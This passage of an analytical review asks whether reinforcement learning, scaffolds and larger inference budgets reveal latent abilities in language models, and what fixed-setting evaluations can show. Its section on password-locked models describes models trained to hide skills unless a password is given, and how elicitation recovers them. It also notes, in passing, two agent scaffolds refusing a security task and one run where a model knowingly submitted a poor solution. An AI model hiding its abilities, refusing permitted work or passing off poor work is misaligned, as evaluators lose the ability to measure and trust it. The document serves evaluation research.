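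Other results mostly fit this account. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chain calculations together only if the model had first seen some short chains. In *OMEGA* (2025), training greatly improved single mathematical skills but left scores near zero on most problems that needed a new kind of strategy. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that training can teach behaviour almost absent from the base model if the reward is correct and frequent enough to guide it. A reward for the final answer alone does not give this guidance. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) reports that, with such a reward, the number of checked answers needed to improve much on the base model grows exponentially in the worst case.

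Qu argues that we can't say whether reinforcement learning creates abilities until we specify what the base model can do. I think this is right and settles the general dispute. Training makes occasional successes reliable, and under favourable conditions it also combines existing skills into procedures that the model almost never produced before. We don't yet know how much of each happens in the largest models, because the most carefully controlled experiments used models with four billion weights or fewer.

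### Knowing how and knowing when

If training combines existing skills, those skills should be detectable in the base model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for them in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by building a hybrid of a base model and its trained version. The base model writes the text while the trained model processes the same text. Wherever their predicted next tokens differ, a program identifies the kind of reasoning step the trained model is about to take, such as checking a result or setting a smaller goal. The program then adjusts the base model's internal activity to produce that kind of step.

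On GSM8K, one base model scored 69.5%, its trained version 97.2% and the hybrid 95.5%, although the program intervened on only about one token in nine. Across four models trained by reinforcement learning and three mathematics tests, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the difference in score between the base and trained models. When the researchers adjusted the activity in random directions instead, the hybrids did worse than the base models alone, so the gain depended on the direction of the adjustment.

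When Venhoff and colleagues tested distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's written solutions, the hybrids recovered only 11% of the difference. This agrees with Yue and colleagues, who found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, raised a model's score at every number of attempts. The stronger model can pass on methods that the distilled model would not have produced on its own. But Venhoff and colleagues accept that their technique may be worse at detecting what distilled models learn.

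The title of their paper slightly overstates what the base models can do. The hybrid depends on the trained model throughout, and choosing the right step at the right time is a large part of solving a problem. When the researchers chose the kind of step at random, recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Even with the right choices, the two largest hybrids recovered only about 50% to 60% of the difference on the harder tests. The ability to carry out individual steps was latent in the base models, but the ability to solve whole problems reliably was only partly latent.

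### Skills hidden on purpose

In all these experiments, researchers had to infer what the base model could do. They can avoid that by hiding a skill themselves, as Greenblatt and colleagues did in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models performed poorly, and an ordinary search for better prompts was very unlikely to recover the abilities. But anyone with the password could confirm that the abilities were still there. The researchers then tried to recover them without the password and compared the results with what they knew the models could do.

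Training on a small number of high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the locked skill. It often worked even when the demonstrations covered only a narrow range of subjects, which suggests that the training removed the lock rather than teaching the skill again. When researchers had no demonstrations but could judge the model's answers, reinforcement learning often recovered the skill too, though less reliably, as one would expect if it needs some successes to build on. Hofstätter and colleagues ran similar tests in 2025 on models with a lock that was harder to undo, and further training was again more dependable than prompts alone.

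An artificial lock may be easier to remove than the obstacles that hide abilities in ordinary models. The locked model had a complete skill that a fairly small amount of training had hidden. A base model that can do every step of a proof but has never combined them has no complete skill to uncover. A method that unlocks the first model may therefore still miss abilities hidden in other ways. But if a method can't recover a skill that is known to be there, its failure on another model doesn't show that the model lacks the skill.

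### When a few examples are enough

The password experiments support a rule researchers often use. If a model learns to do something from very little data, it probably had the ability already, because so few examples could hardly have taught it. Venhoff and colleagues mention two findings that fit this rule. Training on a single well-chosen example markedly improved a model's reasoning, and changing a tiny part of a model recovered 73% to 90% of the reasoning performance that full training gives.

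The rule is useful, but some things take very little data to learn. One example is enough to teach a model that a door code is 4817, even though it didn't know the code before. A good chess player can learn a variant of the game from a page of rules. The better a model is at learning, the fewer examples it needs, so people who apply the rule to stronger models will more often mistake newly learned abilities for latent ones.

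Qu's experiment shows how misleading the little-data rule can be. Before it saw any combined operations, Gemma failed all 9,600 attempts at the test problems. After 100 examples, and before any reinforcement learning, it succeeded 55% of the time. It is more accurate to say that Gemma already knew the two operations and learned to combine them from the examples than to say, as the rule implies, that the ability to combine them was already present. The other two models had mastered the same operations, but the same 100 examples brought them only to about 5%.

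The rule is more reliable with a comparison, because 100 examples may be "very little data" for one skill and plenty for another. When Qu gave the 100 examples to three models that had learned only one of the operations, all three scored zero. The examples alone were evidently not enough to teach the task, so the models that did improve must have already learned something that helped.

A model may need a lot of training data to show an ability it already had, because the examples are poor or the training method is a bad fit for the model. Even a well-controlled result leaves open whether the model had the whole ability before training or only its parts.

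## Software and tools built around a model: measured effects

Adding a scaffold to a model doesn't change its weights, so an improvement can't come from new skills learned in training. But a scaffold is itself a program and can do part of the work, so the improvement may not come entirely from skills the model already had. Researchers disagree about how much scaffolds matter. Some have found almost no difference between plain and elaborate ones, while others have nearly doubled a model's score by adding one.

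### One task in a simple loop

Suppose someone gives a model a spreadsheet of a town library's loans and asks whether the library lent more books per resident in 2021 or 2022. The model must reply with only a year, but the spreadsheet doesn't include the town's population.

The simplest common scaffold is ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. For example, the question might be whether 2021 or 2022 had more loans per resident. The scaffold first builds a prompt from general instructions, a description of each tool and the question. The model outputs a command to open the file of loan figures. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the prompt, which now shows 48,000 loans in 2021 and 50,000 in 2022. The model then requests a web search, and the scaffold returns a population of 16,000 in 2021 and 20,000 in 2022. The model calculates 3.0 and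 2.5 loans per resident and submits "2021", which ends the loop.

Every part of the scaffold can change the outcome. Without the search tool, the model would have to guess the population. If the search returns a long page, the history may become longer than the model can read at once. The scaffold then has to shorten it and may cut loan figures the model still needs. Some scaffolds avoid this by keeping notes in a separate file. The instructions can also affect whether an answer passes, because a model that answers in a full sentence may fail a test that accepts only a year. In a 2026 analysis, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues list other common components, including written guides to particular kinds of task, calls to other models, steps in which a model criticises its own work, and rules for choosing among several attempts.

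### A planner, an actor and a rater

A simple loop has no separate step for checking the answer. Suppose the search returns the population of the whole county, 80,000 in both years. The model calculates 0.6 and 0.625 loans per resident and submits "2022" without being prompted to recheck the population.

A more elaborate scaffold runs the same model in three roles, each with its own instructions. The planner has no tools and writes a short list of steps: add up the loans, find the town's population, divide. The actor carries out the steps and proposes an answer. The rater accepts it or sends it back with a reason, such as that the actor used the county's population instead of the town's. After a rejection, the planner revises the plan and the actor tries again. This uses extra tokens and may not help, because the rater has the same weights as the actor and can miss the same mistake.

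METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI agents, has a scaffold called Triframe that checks each action before carrying it out. Before every step, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the action with the highest rating. This could stop an agent from making a mistake that a rater of finished answers could not undo, such as deleting the wrong file.

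### Commercial scaffolds against simple ones

Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned their programming scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, to their own models. In February 2026, METR checked whether testing models in general-purpose scaffolds had led it to underrate them. It compared the time horizons of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and of OpenAI's GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes at a given success rate.

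METR used a bootstrap to test whether chance could explain the differences, drawing many random samples from its results and recalculating the time horizons for each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which favours neither. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favours Triframe but is not statistically significant.

METR repeated the test of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, because the results had not clearly levelled off at 8 million and the scaffold might have needed more. The time horizon barely changed. The transcripts suggest another explanation for the commercial scaffolds' results, which is that companies design them for a person who checks in on the work, and the test had no such person. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering the user further help. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached the last step of its plan, found that its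 solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

All four scaffolds let the model act, see what happened and act again. METR did not test either model without such a loop, so its result does not show that scaffolds are unimportant. METR also thought that better prompts might improve the commercial scaffolds moderately, and that GPT-5-Codex, a separate model, might do better in Codex than GPT-5 did, though probably not by more than a factor of two.

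### Up to 28 points on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found much larger differences. GAIA tests general assistants on questions, many of which involve searching the web and reading files. Five models each tried 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times in each of three scaffolds: ReAct, the planner, actor and rater design described above, and one in which the model writes a plan and then starts afresh to carry it out. The table gives the share of correct answers to the harder questions, excluding runs that a software fault ended early.

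| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

The largest gap is 28 points, for Opus. Some of this gap may come from the tools rather than from how the scaffold organised the work, because ReAct had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor.

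The software fault makes the gap even more uncertain. Anthropic's service began to return an error code that the testing software could not read, which spoiled 314 runs, all by Claude models in the two scaffolds with planners. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap for Opus falls to 14 points. Leaving them out assumes that they would have gone as well as the others, but they may have involved hard questions more often, because the fault occurred after the software had cut web addresses from a long history.

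The two scaffolds with planners had the same tools, so the fairest comparison is between them. The difference is about 1 point for Opus. It is 26 points for Haiku, the weakest model, and 11 points in the opposite direction for Gemini. A scaffold can evidently matter a lot even when the tools stay the same, but the best scaffold for one model may be a poor choice for another.

Before collecting data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, as predicted. On the harder questions it was 26, 22 and 28, and Starace concluded that the gap will not necessarily shrink as models improve. That conclusion depends heavily on including ReAct, which had different tools from the other scaffolds. Between the two scaffolds with the same tools, the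 gap on the harder questions falls from 26 points for Haiku to 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. Gemini's 11-point gap is a better reason to doubt the prediction, because Gemini was one of the strongest models tested.

Agents in ReAct also made more tool calls, averaging 22 on a harder question versus 9 and 6 in the other scaffolds. In runs where a tool call failed, they still reached the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for agents with a rater and 51% for agents with a fixed plan. Plans and raters may help agents recover from errors, but Starace did not test that explanation.

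### A hundredfold difference in cost

Gundlach and colleagues took their data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on tests of programming, web browsing and scientific work. Most tests had both a scaffold built for that test and a generalist one. In the most extreme cases, switching to the specialist scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. The team estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a good scaffold can reduce costs as much as two years of progress would.

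The team then compared how well the scaffold and the model predicted scores. Cost and the choice of test together accounted for about 52% of the variation in scores. Adding the scaffold to these two factors improved the prediction more than adding the model did.

This comparison depends on which models and scaffolds the leaderboard included. All 18 models were leading ones at some point, and including a few very weak models would have made the choice of model look more important. The calculation also adjusted for cost first. Since better models usually cost more, it may have attributed some of their advantage to price.

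Most of the scaffolds appear on only one test, which makes it hard to tell a good scaffold from an easy test, although Gundlach and colleagues designed their calculation to reduce this problem. Most comparisons also use the same generalist scaffold, in which the model has to write Python code for every action, even a web search. A specialist scaffold may therefore look good only because the generalist one suits the task badly. Gundlach and colleagues add that the specialists may be too closely fitted to their tests to work well elsewhere, and that they cannot tell from their data which component of a scaffold caused its effect.

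Some scaffolds helped every model. On a test of scientific programming, a scaffold that had the model debug its own code consistently raised accuracy and lowered cost. But on GAIA, switching from the generalist scaffold to a specialist one helped some models and made others perform worse.

### Models trained inside one scaffold

In the leaderboard data, Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one test. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that a company can train its model and scaffold to suit each other. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested how open models trained in one scaffold perform in others, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The table gives the percentage of problems that two base models and their trained versions solved in four scaffolds.

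| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained by Nebius in OpenHands | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained by SWE-Lego in OpenHands | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |

"Untrained" here means without the extra training in a scaffold. That training nearly doubled the Nebius model's score in OpenHands, but added only about 6 points in mini-swe-agent, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of code. The SWE-Lego model fell to 8.4% in OpenCode because it wrote its tool requests in a format that OpenCode could not read, so most of its attempts contained no usable action. A tester who tried only OpenCode would have concluded that training had made the model worse at programming.

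Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the uneven scores to training, because the untrained models' scores varied by fewer points. But the untrained models also started from lower scores. Moving from OpenHands to mini-swe-agent cut the untrained Qwen3-32B's score by 72% and the SWE-Lego version's by only 29%. The Nebius model's score, however, fell by 44% before training and 59% after. Training in one scaffold clearly creates some dependence on it, but mini-swe-agent also seems to be harder for most of these models to use.

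The team also trained a related model on 576 successful Claude Code runs, each of which included a written plan. In Claude Code, the trained model scored 13 points higher with a plan than the original model did without one. The gain was 7 points in mini-swe-agent and 3.4 in OpenCode, so part of what the model learned carried over to scaffolds it had never used.

### How the results fit together

METR, Starace and Gundlach and colleagues measured different things. METR compared well-made scaffolds with one another, while the leaderboard also includes scaffolds that suit their task badly. Replacing a scaffold that leaves out a tool or hides information can make a large difference, but improving one that already works may do very little.

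The tasks and token budgets differed too. METR gave its agents millions of tokens for programming and similar work, enough for an agent in a simple loop to notice a mistake and start again. Starace's agents averaged only 3,000 to 5,000 tokens on the harder questions, with the models' extended reasoning switched off. A separate planning step may have made up for some of the reasoning the models would normally have done.

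METR's measure also leaves out cost. If one scaffold reaches the same time horizon as another for a hundredth of the money, METR would correctly report no difference in time horizon, and Gundlach and colleagues would correctly report a hundredfold difference in cost.

A model can do badly in a good scaffold because its developer trained it in another. Opus 4.5 did about equally well in ReAct and Claude Code, but a model with less varied training might not. So there is no single figure for how much scaffolds matter. A small difference between two good scaffolds is also weak evidence that a model has no latent ability left, because both may lack the same tool.

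### Scaffolds that do the work

A scaffold can raise a score without revealing anything about the model inside it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), strong models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones. The tests were about what characters in a story know, believe or want. Each strong model received 195 questions with answers and could write any program around the weak model. The team then ran each program on 3,900 questions.

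The weak model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored 49% by itself. With the 57 scaffolds it averaged 76%, and with the best one, written by GPT-5.5, it scored 91%. A scaffold designed by people did slightly better, at 94%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 62% without a scaffold, so adding a good scaffold helped more than switching to the larger model.

But the best scaffold answered 86% of the questions with ordinary code and fixed rules, so GPT-5.4-mini contributed to at most 14%. A scaffold written by Opus 4.7 answered almost every question with such code and scored 88%. It would have scored about the same with a model that picked words at random, so by the weaker-system test of latency it revealed no ability in GPT-5.4-mini. The ability to solve the questions came from Opus 4.7, which had worked out a method and written it as a program before the test began.

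Code could replace the model so easily because some of the questions follow a pattern. In one of the four tests, the answer usually depends on whether a character saw something change, and code answered 94% of the questions on average. It answered only 36% in a test based on longer social situations, where the wording is harder to reduce to rules.

In other runs, the weak model did more. One scaffold written by Sonnet 4.6 scored 87%, but code answered only 46% of the questions, so GPT-5.4-mini must have got most of the rest right. GPT-5.4-mini also wrote scaffolds for itself, which raised its score from 49% to an average of 66% or 71%, depending on the programming environment. This gain is the study's best evidence of latent ability, because no stronger model helped. However, part of that ability was skill at writing programs that answer such questions, not at working out what a character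 believes.

Qian and colleagues suggest that scaffolds mainly recover abilities that a model has but does not use reliably. They point out that scores rose most where the model had done worst. But a scaffold whose code answered the questions itself would produce the same pattern, because a model that already scores 98% can gain only 2 points.

A scaffold can also make a model perform below its ability. Another model, Gemini-3.5-flash, scored 76% without a scaffold, and scaffolds raised its average. But it did worse with scaffolds in 9 of 20 combinations of test and scaffold-writing model, mostly on tests where it had done well without them.

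The plans in the DCAS experiments raise the same question about credit. Working in Claude Code, Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 42.8% of the software problems without a plan, 48.2% with its own plan and 57.8% with a plan from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The planner could explore the code for up to 500 turns before writing a plan, and a good plan might identify the fault and explain how to fix it. The 5.4-point gain from Qwen's own plan is fair evidence of what it could do if it planned, but the further 9.6 points depended on Sonnet.

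### A field test beside professionals

ARTEMIS is the scaffold from the late-2025 security contest that Clark took as evidence of a capability overhang. According to Clark, it has a supervisor that creates as many sub-agents as it needs, with instructions for each, and a separate module that sorts their findings. The ten professionals each found 3 to 13 valid weaknesses in the university network of about 8,000 machines. Clark reports that AI systems with a suitable scaffold could match professionals, and that some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a person.

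The contest is good evidence of what a model and scaffold can do together, because people did the same job on the same network. It is weaker evidence of why ARTEMIS beat the other scaffolds, since ARTEMIS differed from them in many ways at once and two of them refused the task.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The largest arrangement of this kind so far produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof, which OpenAI published in September 2026, shows that the equations can break down: under a smooth outside force, a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents, all running an unreleased model, found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within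 their group. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on the Navier–Stokes problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calculated that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

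If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, each would have written about 13 million tokens and sent about three messages an hour. One agent working at that pace would have needed 100 years to write the same total. Using that many tokens in four days therefore required running many agents at once, but the agents may not have needed to work together. If each agent, working alone, had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 63%, and a check in Lean would show which one had.

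OpenAI's account offers some evidence that sharing helped. Staff used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to others, including the group that found the proof. They also gave agents the solution to a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents had solved that problem in about 50 hours. But even if the agents used these ideas, they might have found the proof without them.

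During the run, staff also moved agents over from other problems and replaced the model with a further-trained version when one became available. The success therefore doesn't show what one fixed model could do in a better arrangement. OpenAI started the effort after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two problems of this kind, which gave it a reason to try but not a method. The rumour concerned Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the Euler equations. OpenAI denies seeing their work before they released it, but says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

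Smaller experiments have compared the two more fairly. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave teams and single agents the same tools, prompts and computing budget in 260 combinations of model, arrangement and test. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, a team whose members worked independently scored 70.0% lower than a single agent. Extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a test.

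Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested questions that require putting several facts together. With equal numbers of reasoning tokens, a single agent matched or beat every kind of team, except when the budget was too small for useful reasoning. They explain this with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent has read and worked out, and M the messages that a team would write from C. Then

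I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can't reveal more about the answer than the material it came from, and it may leave something out. An agent that made perfect use of C would therefore do at least as well as one that saw only M.

Real models make imperfect use of what they read, especially when it is long and cluttered, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive in those conditions. The Navier–Stokes effort is an extreme case, because no single agent could have read 130 billion tokens and kept track of them. The work had to be divided somehow, but that doesn't show that the agents had to exchange messages.

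To find out whether the arrangement mattered, OpenAI would have to try several unsolved problems in different ways, using the same total number of tokens each time. One set of agents could share ideas as before, while another set with the same weights worked in isolation. If the isolated agents solved as many problems, the number of attempts would explain the success. A third set could use the original arrangement with a weaker model, such as GPT-6 Astra. If the weaker model did as well as the stronger one, the arrangement would explain most of the success.

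Testing these three arrangements on ten problems would take thirty runs, which would cost $195 million at $6.5 million each. Problems like the Euler one would be far cheaper. The Euler result took about 5,000 hours of agent time, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. If an hour of agent time cost the same in both cases, each run would cost about $37,000, and all thirty about $1.1 million.

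## What a test in one fixed setting can and cannot show

Few testers have the resources to try a model in several arrangements. Most choose one scaffold, one set of tools and one inference budget, and report a single score. The result of such a fixed-setting evaluation is good evidence of how the model performs in that setting. Readers usually want to know something broader, such as whether the model can do a kind of work at all, and a success is much stronger evidence on that question than a failure.

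### What a failure rules out

A success in one setting shows that the model is able to do the task, provided the success wasn't luck and the setting didn't supply the answer. A failure shows only that the model didn't succeed in that setting. To show that the model is unable to do the task, a tester would have to show that s(m, c) is low for every c in C, where C now stands for all the settings a user could reach.

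The size of C depends on who can use the model. If only its developer can run it, C may be fairly small. Once the model is on sale, C includes every scaffold a customer can write and every budget a customer can afford, and it keeps growing as long as the model stays available. If the developer publishes the weights, users can also train the model further. This training changes the system, so a capability it produces may not count as latent, but anyone worried about misuse has to consider it.

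Failures count as evidence, but less than people tend to think. If a model fails all of 100 independent runs, its success rate in that setting is probably below 3%. That limit doesn't apply to its success rate with a better tool, and another thousand runs without the tool would only make the tester surer about the setting already tested. Similarly, finding more ice-age camps without farms wouldn't show whether the people who lived there could have farmed under other conditions.

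Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can do a certain task in at least one setting that users could reach. If the model can do it, her usual test will reveal this 60% of the time. After the model fails the test, she should still think there is a 29% chance that it can do the task. If she had used a more thorough test that reveals such abilities 95% of the time, the chance after a failure would be 5%. Testers rarely know how often their tests reveal such abilities, although experiments with deliberately hidden skills give a rough estimate for skills hidden in that way.

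### The same models with larger budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured the effect of one part of the setting, the compute a model can use during a test. It ran five tests with unusually large compute budgets on three generations of Anthropic's Opus models (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026. It also used its earlier results from two hacking tests, one covering ten models and the other five.

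In the main experiment, every model worked in the same simple ReAct loop. When the history grew past 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers in one run, but the run ended early if another model judged that it was repeating itself. Each model made ten runs at each task. In five runs, the only feedback was that the answer had been saved. In the other five, the feedback showed whether the answer was right or, on the medical test, gave a partial score.

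| Test | Tasks | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget tried | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | 86 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
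| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The institute found small gains on both software tests, but it could extend their budgets much less than the others because their usual budgets were already large. The last column therefore divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget. By that measure, scores rose more on TerminalBench than on Humanity's Last Exam, and all six models were still improving on TerminalBench when their tokens ran out. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench still rose little.

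The two gains of about 12 points have spreads almost as large, so they are a poor guide to what any one model would gain. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and some of the newer models may have been trained on them. All these models are well behind today's best, which may respond differently.

### Reading a score as a curve

The institute recommends reporting a curve of scores against budgets instead of one score. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, the score at a budget of t tokens is

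S(t) = (number of runs that have succeeded by t) / (number of runs)

Suppose a model attempts a problem five times. Four runs succeed, after 0.4, 0.9, 3 and 8 million tokens, and the fifth has not succeeded by 10 million. The score is 40% at 1 million tokens, 60% at 5 million and 80% at 10 million. A tester who stopped these runs at 1 million would report half the score of one who stopped them at 10 million, and neither could tell whether the fifth run would have succeeded at 11 million.

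To judge whether a curve has levelled off, the institute looks at its last stretch:

g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

The cap is the largest budget tried, and g is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in tokens. In the example, g is (80 − 60)/0.301, or about 66, so the score is still rising steeply. The institute treats growth of less than 1 point as weak. By that measure, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on 71 short hacking tasks.

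A flat curve can have opposite causes. One of the hacking tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, with a budget of 100 million tokens. Scores levelled off for both the oldest and the newest of the five models. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had apparently reached the limit of its ability at a low score, whereas the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed most of the steps and had little left to gain.

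The curve can also overstate what a model can do. A run keeps its credit for a right answer even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one, so the score can rise with the budget but never fall. When the institute counted only the first or the last answer in runs without feedback, scores dropped on most tests. In runs with feedback, the model is told when an answer is wrong, which a user may not know. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. A programmer can often get such feedback by running the code, but a historian with a new question has no equivalent check. Under the fourth clause of the definition of latency, some of the 25-point gain should be attributed to the marker's feedback rather than to the model.

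### When more tokens would not have helped

The value of a failed run as evidence depends on why it ended. In runs with feedback, the model ran out of tokens in 39% of failures on TerminalBench, 14% on FrontierMath, 8% on Humanity's Last Exam and 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. In nearly all the other failures, the model had started to repeat itself, so more tokens in the same scaffold would probably have produced more of the same answers.

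The models may still have been able to solve those problems. The institute varied the budget and the feedback but used a single scaffold, and the choice of scaffold can change scores by many points. It also gave the models no tools on Humanity's Last Exam or HealthBench, although a search engine would help with many expert questions. The institute describes its results as a lower bound on what simple methods can bring out.

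The way a model uses its tokens can greatly affect its results, as HealthBench shows. Longer runs added almost nothing there, but when the institute divided the same total budget among ten separate runs and counted the best answer, the share of conversations with a good answer (one that scored above the median) rose from 50% to 78%. A user would again need some way to recognise the best of the ten.

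### Why small budgets can hide progress

Newer models reached higher scores at large budgets. On the six tests the institute analysed task by task, each later generation solved a larger share of the tasks in at least two runs. It also solved them more consistently on five tests and with fewer tokens on four. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving.

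Suppose a model scores 30% with 1 million tokens and 32% with 10 million, and its successor scores 35% and 55%. A test with the smaller budget shows 5 points of progress, and one with the larger budget shows 23. If each generation makes better use of a large budget, a test with a fixed budget will miss more progress every year. People who use it to follow trends may then think AI progress is slowing.

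The best arrangement also changes from one generation of models to the next. Splitting the budget among ten runs helped newer models less than older ones on all five main tests. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with the split budget than in a single long run. A tester who keeps an old arrangement so that results stay comparable may be using one that suits each new model slightly less well. Comparing whole curves partly avoids this problem because it includes each model's results with both short and long budgets.

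### From one old model to "AI"

Academic papers often turn a result from one setting into a claim about AI in general. *Frontier Lag* examines how often this happens. Its September 2026 version starts with 112,303 records from a search for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026, and identifies 18,574 that evaluate a model. For 12,668 of these, it compares the model with the best one publicly available when the researchers ran the test. The comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150.

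The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best available, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9). This shortfall has been growing by about 4 points a year. Even so, slightly more than half of the abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" in general. If a paper finds that a small, cheap model with no search tool diagnoses patients badly, a newspaper can easily report that AI cannot diagnose patients.

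The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Fewer than one in five of the papers available in full gave the date of their tests, so the audit had to estimate most dates. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model that had an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may be more careful in choosing a model, so neither figure clearly represents the whole literature.

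Most of this gap tells us little about latent capability, because it is a difference between models, and a newer or larger model is a different system. The lack of reporting on settings is more relevant. Of the papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21% of full texts and 2% of abstracts disclosed whether it was on. A reader who doesn't know whether the mode was on can't tell what a model's failure rules out.

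Several small handicaps can add up. If nine features of a setting each preserve 95% of what the model could do, and their effects are independent, 63% remains. If each preserves 90%, 39% remains. Real handicaps are seldom independent. For example, a larger budget may make up for a poor prompt. The audit did not rerun any of the experiments, so it cannot show how many of the published failures would have succeeded with a better model or setting.

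### Long tasks in tests and short ones at work

Test scores can also overstate how well models perform in ordinary use. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons projected from test scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projections for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's workplace horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September 2026, he projects a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply workplace horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

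Twelve minutes seems very short for agents that often complete work that would take a person hours. The OpenAI figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how the company's own researchers use coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents working without human help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, compared with 23% and 13% in March.

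These results are consistent because the success rate on work tasks falls slowly as the tasks get longer. A standard S-shaped curve through the two October figures puts the 50% horizon at a little over two hours and the 80% horizon at roughly a quarter of an hour, so the horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. An agent with those horizons is unreliable on a twenty-minute job but sometimes finishes a full day's work.

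Part of the gap between test and workplace results comes from measurement. Test tasks have clear descriptions and checked solutions, while an assignment at work may be missing a file or make no sense. If 15% of short assignments fail for reasons no agent could overcome, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. A researcher may also step in to save time when the agent would have finished alone. Task lengths may differ too, since the contractors who set METR's times may have needed longer than a company's own staff would. Naam's long horizons are also projections from an index of test scores, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

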